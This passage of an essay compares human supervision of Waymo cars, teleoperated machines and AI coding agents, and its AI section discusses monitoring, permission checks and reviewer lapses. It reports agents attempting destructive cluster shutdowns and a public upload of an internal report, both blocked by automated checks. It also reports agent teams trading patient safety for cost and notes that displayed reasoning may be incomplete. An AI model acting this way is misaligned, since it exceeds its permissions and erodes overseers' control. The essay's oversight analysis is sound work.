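Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. One decision then replaces hundreds, much as SpaceX's staff set a single collision threshold for thousands of satellites, but a mistake in marking the region would affect every car in it.

San Francisco asked state regulators to go further by requiring emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet size, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where and for how long cars stall. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. In early January, Waymo had declined to say how many cars stalled (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026), but it released the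 number of stops three weeks later.

At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologized and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents. But it would not disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). One supervisor asked how the company could justify relying on agents in the Philippines during a local emergency. A Waymo manager answered that the agents' location had made no difference, which is plausible, since the delay came from the number of requests. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a state law required driverless car companies to have a hotline by July 1, 2026, that let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds.

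In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could disrupt the mobile network as well as the traffic lights. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with its agents, but hundreds of cars doing this at once could block streets that ambulances need.

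### California's freeway ban

The state intervened again on November 11, 2026, when the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety." On November 5, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On Interstate 280, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

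Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones even after the company had made corrections and restricted them, the DMV said in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo said the incidents at the construction site caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued to operate on city streets. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway service.

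These incidents expose a gap in any system that relies on the car to request help. If the software misreads a closure but registers no uncertainty, it sends no request, and no agent sees the scene. More agents would not have helped, but someone monitoring the fleet might have noticed the first car in the closure and kept the others out, if they were far enough behind.

### What the crash record measures

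Waymo's cars were nevertheless involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to a company analysis that Fortune reported in November. In *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Loupia (2026) writes that the difference was 841 crashes and was more pronounced for pedestrians and cyclists. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance.

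Waymo chose the method for this comparison, but outside researchers found a similar pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles of Waymo driving. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The remote agents deserve little direct credit for this. Waymo says that its software does the braking and swerving, and that it did not design remote assistance to prevent collisions in real time. Agents may prevent some crashes indirectly by guiding cars through confusing places, but they can also cause errors, as with the school bus. The crash totals do not separate these effects, and they leave out other harms, such as the ambulance's 40-minute delay.

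Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the assistants are effectively remote drivers, and that the important question is whether the car and the assistant together are acceptably safe. By that standard, they do well at avoiding crashes but did badly when hundreds of cars needed help on the same evening.

The crash record fits poorly with Shneiderman's 2020 paper, which rated the self-driving cars of the time as highly automated but with inadequate human control, and set a goal of high levels of both by 2040. Shneiderman accepted less human control in standardized settings such as elevator shafts. City streets are far more varied, but Waymo's cars reduced injury crashes with no one driving them and with passengers who have about as much control as they would in an elevator. This is strong evidence against requiring a person to control each car while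 it moves.

Shneiderman could answer that a city also needs control over the whole fleet, and that the power cut and the construction closures support this. Air traffic managers hold flights on the ground before a sector becomes too busy, and Zoox similarly offers fewer taxis when its operators are stretched. Waymo's own staff could have suspended service earlier on December 20. Regulators can also control a whole fleet. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV took all of the company's driverless cars off the state's freeways with one change to its permit.

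## How delay and numbers limit a human operator

The delay to Mars is more than ten thousand times as long as the delay in remote surgery, but the same formula describes how delay limits direct control in both. Simple arithmetic also gives the maximum number of machines one operator can handle, although people usually reach their limit sooner. An operator's attention also tends to fade when a machine seldom needs help, but no formula covers this.

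### The fastest correction a person can make

An operator keeping a remote camera pointed at a target turns it back faster the further off it is. Engineers describe the strength of this response by its crossover frequency, in radians per second. At a crossover frequency of 2, the operator responds to an error of 10 degrees by turning the camera at 20 degrees per second. The operator can correct disturbances much slower than the crossover frequency, but has little effect on faster ones.

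With a total delay of T seconds, the operator responds to the error as it was T seconds ago. The camera settles on the target only if the crossover frequency is below π/(2T). At exactly that value, the camera swings back and forth forever, and each full swing takes 4T seconds. As the camera reaches the target, the operator is still responding to the largest error, which occurred a quarter of a full swing earlier, and so turns the camera past the target. Above the limit, every swing is larger than the last. Penin and Matsumoto (2002), in *Teleoperation With Time Delay*, explain that the feedback then adds to the error it should reduce.

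| Total delay | Highest stable crossover frequency | Time for one swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 6.3 radians per second | 1 second |
| 2 seconds | 0.79 radians per second | 8 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 0.0013 radians per second | 80 minutes |

The total includes the operator's own reaction time. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as typical for a pilot, so the first row describes a fairly slow person with no link delay. A round-trip link delay of 0.25 seconds would halve that person's limit.

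To reach the target without overshooting, the operator must keep the strength of the response below about a quarter of the limit. With a total delay of two seconds, a camera that is 10 degrees off should turn at less than 2 degrees per second. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* reports that a real-time tracking experiment with a human operator supported a limit of this kind. But the formula applies to someone who only reacts to errors. An operator who can predict the target's path can start a correction before the error appears on the screen.

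### Moving and waiting

Operators can avoid the instability by giving up continuous control. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) put a delay between people and a simple remote hand that could move in two directions and grasp. Without being told to, most of them began to make a movement, wait to see the result, and make the next one. They could still work accurately this way. According to Penin and Matsumoto, Ferrell's experiments also showed that a delay of 0.3 seconds was enough to disrupt continuous control.

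Moving and waiting makes the time for a task predictable. It is roughly the time without delay plus one round-trip delay for every wait. A task of ten two-second moves, with a wait after each, takes 20 seconds without delay, 22.5 seconds with a delay of 0.25 seconds, and 40 seconds with a delay of two seconds. With a delay of 20 minutes, it takes three hours and 20 minutes.

Real tasks often require the operator to wait many more times. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested three students on a mechanical arm that copied the movements of their own arm and hand, with the video picture delayed by 3.5 seconds. The students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and lowered a plate over a peg. They took about ten times as long as they did without the delay, and each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds.

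The delay hurt precise work most. Without it, the students had made up for the flat television picture by moving an object quickly back and forth until it looked right. They couldn't do this when they had to wait 3.5 seconds to see the result of each movement. Waiting also caused errors because the students' hands drifted while they tried to hold still, and even breathing could move the arm noticeably.

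In *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays* (1983), Pennington, at NASA, had four people use a simulated arm to insert a probe into a series of holes. At every delay tested, from 0.25 to 2 seconds, they moved the arm and then waited to see the result. With the better of two sets of controls, a run took about 137 seconds on average, plus 145 seconds for each second of delay, as if each run included 145 waits. The delay made people slower but no less accurate. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery, the researchers had to impose a time limit and a set pace to stop people from pausing.

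### When the machine can't stop

A remotely piloted aircraft keeps moving while its pilot waits for the image to arrive. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (2022), Thirtyacre tested how delay affects pilots in dogfights, one of the fastest kinds of flying. Twenty-nine fighter pilots each flew 12 fights in a virtual-reality simulator, 348 in all, with round-trip delays from zero to 1.25 seconds. The score was based on the positions of the two aircraft near the end of the fight and ranged from 1, for a pilot directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, to −1 for the reverse.

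A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference. At 1.25 seconds, the average score fell by 0.41 in fights that started at high speed and by 0.47 in those that started at low speed. Between evenly matched aircraft, a drop that large would probably mean losing the fight. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground. The Reaper's usual delay of one to two seconds would be a serious handicap in a dogfight.

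The results don't rule out remote air combat. Pilots often kept an advantage even with a delay of 1.25 seconds, partly because Thirtyacre had given them a more agile aircraft than the computer-controlled opponent. Delay also did less harm in high-speed fights, where the average score changed little between 0.5 and 1 second, because a pilot holding a steady turn has fewer corrections to make. Thirtyacre recommends automating airspeed control and showing the pilot a prediction of the aircraft's movement.

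In *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties*, Pang, Kendall and Clarke (2025) simulated a remotely piloted F-16 flying between fixed points. The aircraft performed worse as the delay grew or the link became less reliable. At certain delays it circled a point endlessly without reaching it, although a slightly shorter or longer delay could prevent this. A system that works at two tested delays may therefore fail at a delay between them.

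### Putting the fast loop on the machine

Under supervisory control, a computer on the machine reads the sensors and adjusts the motors, so the formula uses the computer's delay instead of the operator's. If that delay is 0.05 seconds, the limit is about 31 radians per second, however far away the operator is. The operator's longer delay affects only the goals the operator sets, which change much more slowly than motor positions.

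This also reduces the number of waits. If a machine can complete the ten-move task from one command, a 20-minute round-trip delay adds 20 minutes instead of 200. If the machine gets stuck halfway and needs new instructions, the delay adds another 20. The time saved therefore depends on how often the machine can finish without help.

Predictive displays leave more to the operator, who moves a simulated arm that responds at once while the real arm follows later. Penin and Matsumoto describe the Roseborough dilemma. If the simulation is inaccurate, the real arm may miss or push too hard, but if it were perfect, engineers could program the whole task and would not need an operator. In practice, a rough simulation is still useful when the arm can yield slightly on contact. In *Space teleoperation through time delay*, Sheridan (1993) lists switching to this kind of local control on contact as an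 option for supervisory control.

Force feedback works badly over a long delay. The operator feels a push from a contact that happened seconds earlier, and the push moves the same hand controlling the robot arm. Sheridan reports that both theory and experiments showed this makes the system unstable.

### How many machines one operator can handle

Once a machine can work alone for a while, its operator can attend to other machines. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University developed fan-out as a measure of how many machines one operator can handle. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. Fan-out is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the machine the operator is currently helping. A drone that can fly alone for nine minutes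 and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 9/1 + 1, or ten.

This calculation assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. The engineer Mary Cummings and her colleagues therefore added waiting time to interaction time. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another drone, needs time to recall what the waiting drone was doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If these waits total two minutes, the fan-out in the example falls to 9/(1 + 2) + 1, or four.

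Cummings and Paul Mitchell measured such waits in an experiment where each participant supervised four simulated drones. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) reports that including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. The largest cause of the waits was operators failing to notice that a drone needed attention. Even when the drones were automated enough that operators only handled exceptions, the waits reduced the estimate by 36%.

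Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The results suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. That figure comes from one simulated task, so it is only a planning estimate, and the threshold may differ for other jobs.

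Fan-out also assumes that every machine needs separate attention. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Julie Adams and colleagues studied military field exercises where one person directed more than 100 ground and air robots. That person chose tactics for groups of robots, and software assigned the individual movements. The commander's estimated workload sometimes passed the overload threshold, but only briefly. This is good evidence that one person can direct a large group with a common task, but weaker evidence for machines with unrelated problems. It also comes from a very experienced commander.

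### Why averages mislead

If 3,000 machines each sent one question every half hour, and each question took an operator 30 seconds to handle, the fleet would send 100 questions a minute and keep an average of 50 operators busy. In terms of fan-out, each machine would have a neglect time of 29.5 minutes and an interaction time of half a minute, so one operator could handle 60 machines. The fleet size matches Waymo's in February 2026, but the question rate is made up.

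Fifty operators would not be enough, because questions arrive irregularly and any backlog would take a long time to clear. To keep each operator busy no more than 70% of the time, the company would need 72. If the machines' problems were unrelated, 72 operators would almost always be enough.

A power cut gives many machines the same problem at once. If each machine then sends questions ten times as often, the company needs 500 operators. If it has only 72, they can answer 144 questions a minute. Should the surge last and every machine wait for its answer before continuing, about 2,570 of the 3,000 machines will be stopped at any moment, for an average of about 18 minutes each. Waymo's cars didn't all stop in San Francisco's 2025 power cut, but a staffing level that is comfortable on an ordinary day can quickly become inadequate.

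The average workload can also obscure the effect of a single long emergency. If an operator with 60 machines spends ten minutes on one of them, about 20 questions come in from the other 59 in the meantime. Other operators can take those questions if they have time to spare, which is another reason to have more staff than the average workload requires.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Adding operators would not help if they had lost the skill to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. The operator gets little practice at the manual work but has to do it when something has gone wrong and it is harder than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems,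 which rarely need help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Stephen Casner and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even when they had practiced little. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing an instrument failure. These results partly support Bainbridge, but suggest that practice at thinking through a flight matters more than practice at handling the controls.

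Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies done without the AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The change appeared within months. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop.

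### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge also doubted that people could watch a machine effectively for long when little happened. The evidence went back to Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied why wartime radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% in the first half hour and more than 25% in the second, and the rate then changed little for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

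Later researchers have confirmed the decline but disagree about its cause. People may become worse at distinguishing a signal from background noise, or they may become more reluctant to report one. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) found evidence of both, and of lapses in which people stopped paying attention altogether. Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues (2023) replied that the reluctance and the lapses were the general causes. The cause matters for design because rewards or clearer instructions might make people more willing to report a signal, but would do little for someone who can no longer distinguish it from noise.

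Laboratory tasks may also exaggerate the problem. In real control rooms, staff talk, take breaks and do other work, and alarms direct their attention. Cummings and colleagues (2013) had people supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours with very little to do. Participants were distracted much of the time, but some still performed well. Distraction alone is therefore a poor measure of safety, which depends on whether the operator notices the rare event in time.

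### Trusting the machine too much

Even alert operators may accept a machine's mistakes, a tendency known as automation bias. They may miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested students on a simulated flight task, giving some of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. Both groups had accurate gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

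Experts make the same kind of error, though experience gives some protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

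In experiments on advice to public officials in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people didn't follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. This challenges the idea that people defer to computers as such, but an operator can still accept bad advice from either. Checking a reliable machine only occasionally can also be sensible, because every check takes time from other work. The operator then has to focus on checking the decisions where an error would do the most harm.

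### How far design and training help

Defenders of human control can reply that these are problems of badly designed jobs. Better controls and displays do make a large difference. In Pennington's experiment, people took about 460 seconds with no delay when cruder controls made them move the arm one joint at a time. With better controls, the same people took about 427 seconds even with a two-second delay. However, neither set of controls removed the delay's effect, and people still had to move and wait.

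Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) found that people who temporarily took a task back from the automation were better at spotting its failures afterwards. Bainbridge had suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift. Taking manual control is practical in an aircraft or a power plant, but harder where the machine is faster than any person or where manual control would be dangerous.

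Realistic training is a more promising remedy for automation bias than a warning that the machine can be wrong. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants experience failures of a diagnostic aid during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, but they were still at risk of following bad advice. This small laboratory study doesn't show how long the benefit would last among people who then see no failure for months.

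The evidence therefore supports designing and training for these limits, but not assuming they will disappear. Most of the experiments lasted hours, while operators may work with the same system for years. Training also takes operators away from their consoles, so a company that trains them needs more staff, and it can't make up for a large shortage of operators. In the example of the 3,000 machines, if operators learned to answer in 15 seconds instead of 30, the company would still need 250 of them on duty during the surge. With only 72, it would have to take machines out of service or give one answer to many machines at once.

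## What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to take many steps toward a goal. A coding agent, for example, can take a bug report, search the program for the cause, edit the files, run tests and submit the fix. Its user sees the work almost as it happens, without a long transmission delay. But the agent works faster than anyone can read, and one person can run many agents at once.

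### Control rooms for coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents have borrowed terms from spaceflight. On October 28, 2025, GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, launched a page called "mission control." The page puts all of a user's tasks in one place and lets the user guide an agent while it works, according to GitHub's *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* (2025). GitHub also promised in *Introducing Agent HQ* to add agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. In February 2026, OpenAI followed with a desktop app that it calls "a command center for agents" in *Introducing the Codex app*.

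In GitHub's mission control, the user sees a log of each agent's actions and stated reasons, the files it has changed, and the results of automatic tests. GitHub's *How to orchestrate agents using mission control* lists signs that an agent has gone wrong, such as repeated test failures, changes to files outside the task, and several attempts at the same failed approach. The user can pause the agent, send it a correction, or stop it and start again with better instructions. A correction takes effect only after the agent finishes its current step. At the end, the agent submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a person can inspect before adding them to the program.

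OpenAI's app gives each agent its own copy of the code. By default, the agent can edit files only in the folder or branch where it is working. It has to ask permission to run commands that need more access, such as network access, but users can write rules that let some of these commands run automatically.

These products have little in common with the control room in Houston, where NASA had many controllers for one spacecraft. One GitHub user supervises several agents and doesn't have to watch them. GitHub suggests two ways of working, and one is to step away and come back when the agents have finished, which is closer to how a rover team operates.

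| System | Who decides what | Time for a decision | Machines per operator | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci | The surgeon makes each movement | Fractions of a second | Less than one | The bedside team takes over |
| Reaper | The pilot sets the course and the autopilot holds it | Seconds | Less than one | The aircraft flies a stored route |
| Perseverance | The team sets goals and waypoints and the rover steers | Hours | Far less than one | The rover stops and waits |
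| Air traffic control | The controller clears a path and the pilots fly it | Seconds to minutes | Often a dozen or more | The pilots keep flying |
| Waymo | The software drives and staff answer its questions | Seconds | About 43 | The car stops or pulls over |
| Coding agents | The user sets the task and the agent chooses the steps | Seconds to hours | From one to thousands | The agent stops, and the user can discard its changes |

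The separate copies of the code give programmers an advantage over operators of physical machines. A surgeon can't try a cut on a duplicate patient, but a programmer can let an agent finish its work and still reject it. This protection ends when the agent does something outside its copy, like sending an e-mail or deleting a customer database. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its Claude model to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

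Review also limits how many agents a person can use. If an agent works for 30 minutes and its changes take 10 minutes to review, the fan-out formula gives 30/10 + 1, or four agents per person. If the agent does the same work in 10 minutes, the fan-out falls to two. Faster agents increase a person's output only until that person is reviewing all the time.

### What users approve and when they step in

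The same Anthropic study examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes three months earlier.

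Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary. The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate can't settle which interpretation is right, because it doesn't show how many mistakes users missed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

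The study's figures for other companies' agents are less reassuring. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because the method sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Agents also limit their own autonomy by asking questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. As with Waymo's cars, asking helps only when the software detects that it is uncertain.

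#### The evidence on permission requests

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks, without telling them what the study measured. One permission request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more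 requests.

The testers would have added little as a second check. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These results warrant caution because the testers had no projects of their own to lose and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Anthropic also didn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands, which matters because users would turn off a check that blocks too much. Cursor, which makes a competing tool, says that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

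On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This recreates Bainbridge's irony, because a user who has stopped reviewing commands has to resume when the agent is doing something unusual. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

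Other researchers have also found that close supervision is hard to keep up. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 30.8% reviewed changes step by step, and that 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, in which users' oversight often lapsed without their noticing. In a follow-up experiment, 36 people supervised a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failing and sometimes wrong with no outward sign. The last kind is the hardest test of supervisors because nothing alerts them to the error.

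One explanation is that approving an agent's actions is harder than it looks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the approver has to judge each step as an expert in the task while keeping track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions. Current interfaces don't support this well. On this view, poor interface design is partly why only 13.6% of dangerous commands were rejected.

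Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in this position, but the evidence supports it. Any alternative must still let people find unwanted behavior and react to it effectively, as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) requires.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, a team of AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, by proving that the equations describing fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started.

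Suppose someone had checked each agent for one minute in every hour. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would have needed 880,000 minutes of checking, or about 14,700 hours. That would have taken about 167 people working at any given time, or 500 in total across three shifts. This is an upper bound, because OpenAI added agents along the way.

A minute would not be enough to understand what an agent was doing. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), or about 110,000 words per agent per hour at three-quarters of a word per token. In that minute, a person would read 250 words, about 0.2% of an agent's hourly output. Reading everything would take about 74,000 people, even if they could read mathematics as fast as a novel.

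OpenAI's staff also gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, including proving that solutions to the equations always stay smooth and proving that they can break down. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They used OpenAI's Codex agent to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to the others. The staff made these decisions for whole groups, as did the commander who directed more than 100 robots in military exercises.

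The staff didn't need to read the agents' individual steps because software could check the answer. After the agents finished, another OpenAI model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every logical step. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, but that takes much less work than reading 2.7 million messages between agents.

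Lean checked only the proof, so it would not have revealed an agent's attempt to do something harmful on the way to a correct one. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout, so it relied on automated supervision and preset limits to guard against such behavior. Most other work has no equivalent of Lean, so people would have to check the results as well.

### Practices that could carry over

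Setting limits in advance is the easiest practice to copy. Flight rules set out how to respond to a failure before anyone was under pressure. Similarly, Anthropic designed its automated check never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

Such limits work only if they stay in place. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some operating-system commands to run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. NASA's controllers could not rewrite a flight rule just because it slowed them down. Employers can similarly set limits for agents that individual users cannot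 change.

Having users review a plan before the agent carries it out also looks promising. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some rejections were probably matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully. A plan usually concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reviews research that fits this pattern. People working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone at judgments and decisions, but they gain from working together when creating content or formulating a problem.

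Rover planners have a further advantage because the rover either stays within the plan or stops. An AI agent may find halfway through that its plan doesn't work and switch to another. The user has then approved a plan the agent is no longer following, so a major change should trigger a new review.

Stopping is usually safe for an agent that works on a copy of the code, because the work just pauses, as it does with a rover. Stopping is less safe in the middle of moving a database or making a series of payments, and a stop command may also come too late. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and delete jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automated check blocked the commands before they ran. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends combining a way to pause or take over, a preview of the plan, and a separate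 confirmation before any irreversible step.

Logs are another strength, since software can record every command an agent runs, but they are of little use if no one learns from them. Anthropic described the cluster incident and two others voluntarily, and chose which ones to publish. A confidential reporting system like aviation's would collect reports of mistakes from users of every company's agents and protect the people who report them.

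Training could also carry over. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers already do four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it and reviewing the result. They mostly have to teach themselves how to do it. An employer could borrow from Anthropic's experiment and occasionally show reviewers a fake dangerous command, much as NASA's instructors put false readings on the controllers' consoles. Reviewers would practice rejecting commands, and the employer would learn how often they notice a dangerous one.

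### Naming an agent responsible for safety

Experiments with teams of agents support giving one member responsibility for the safety of the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because catching 95% of the test cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

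The teams usually sacrificed more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete system less often than single agents did. They were also less likely to notice that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they noticed it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap.

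Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. A designated safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average compared with the ordinary team. A safety specification written by the project manager raised it by about 15 points, but unevenly. Combining the two raised it by about 32 points and was the only remedy that worked reliably across models.

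The results were less clear on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The Mythos Preview team scored only 3 points below the single agent, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. All five models came from Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research.

Even so, the sepsis result resembles what happened with Columbia, where no one took responsibility for finding out how much damage the foam had done. Naming a safety lead is an easy precaution. But the lead in these experiments was itself an agent, so a person still has to check that it does the job. An agent also can't lose a license or stand trial, as a surgeon or an air traffic manager can.

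### Where agents differ from the earlier machines

The earlier systems use a limited set of commands. The da Vinci's instruments can move, grip, cut and seal, and the collision-avoidance system TCAS gives pilots only a few instructions. Engineers can check such a list for dangerous combinations and block them. An AI agent accepts any request its user can put into words, and can write a new program to carry it out.

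The danger of a command may also depend on facts that the command doesn't show. Uploading code to a company's private storage is routine, but uploading it to a public site is a leak. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked the attempt. Anthropic has since changed the check to look up whether some destinations are public or private, which a hurried user might not do.

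Rover planners can test a drive in simulation because engineers understand wheels and slopes well, though sand can still behave unexpectedly. A programmer can run an agent's code in a test environment, which is sometimes better than a simulation because it runs the actual code. But tests reveal only the faults they are designed to detect. Dhanorkar found developers treating test results as guarantees that the code was correct. When an agent negotiates with a supplier or answers a patient, no test environment can reproduce how the other person will respond.

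A pilot can compare an aircraft's altitude and speed with known limits, whereas the user of an AI agent reads its reasons in a log, in ordinary language. GitHub advises reading these reasons because they often show what the agent intends before it acts. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that the displayed reasoning may not be all of the model's reasoning. A user who knows exactly what an agent did can therefore still be wrong about why it did it.

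Surgeons, pilots and controllers have to qualify before they do their jobs, while anyone with a subscription can supervise a coding agent. Most tasks carry too little risk to justify licensing every user, but an employer could require a qualification for approving changes to a hospital's records or a bank's payment system. The reviewer would also have to understand the records or the payments, so a general course on AI would not be enough.

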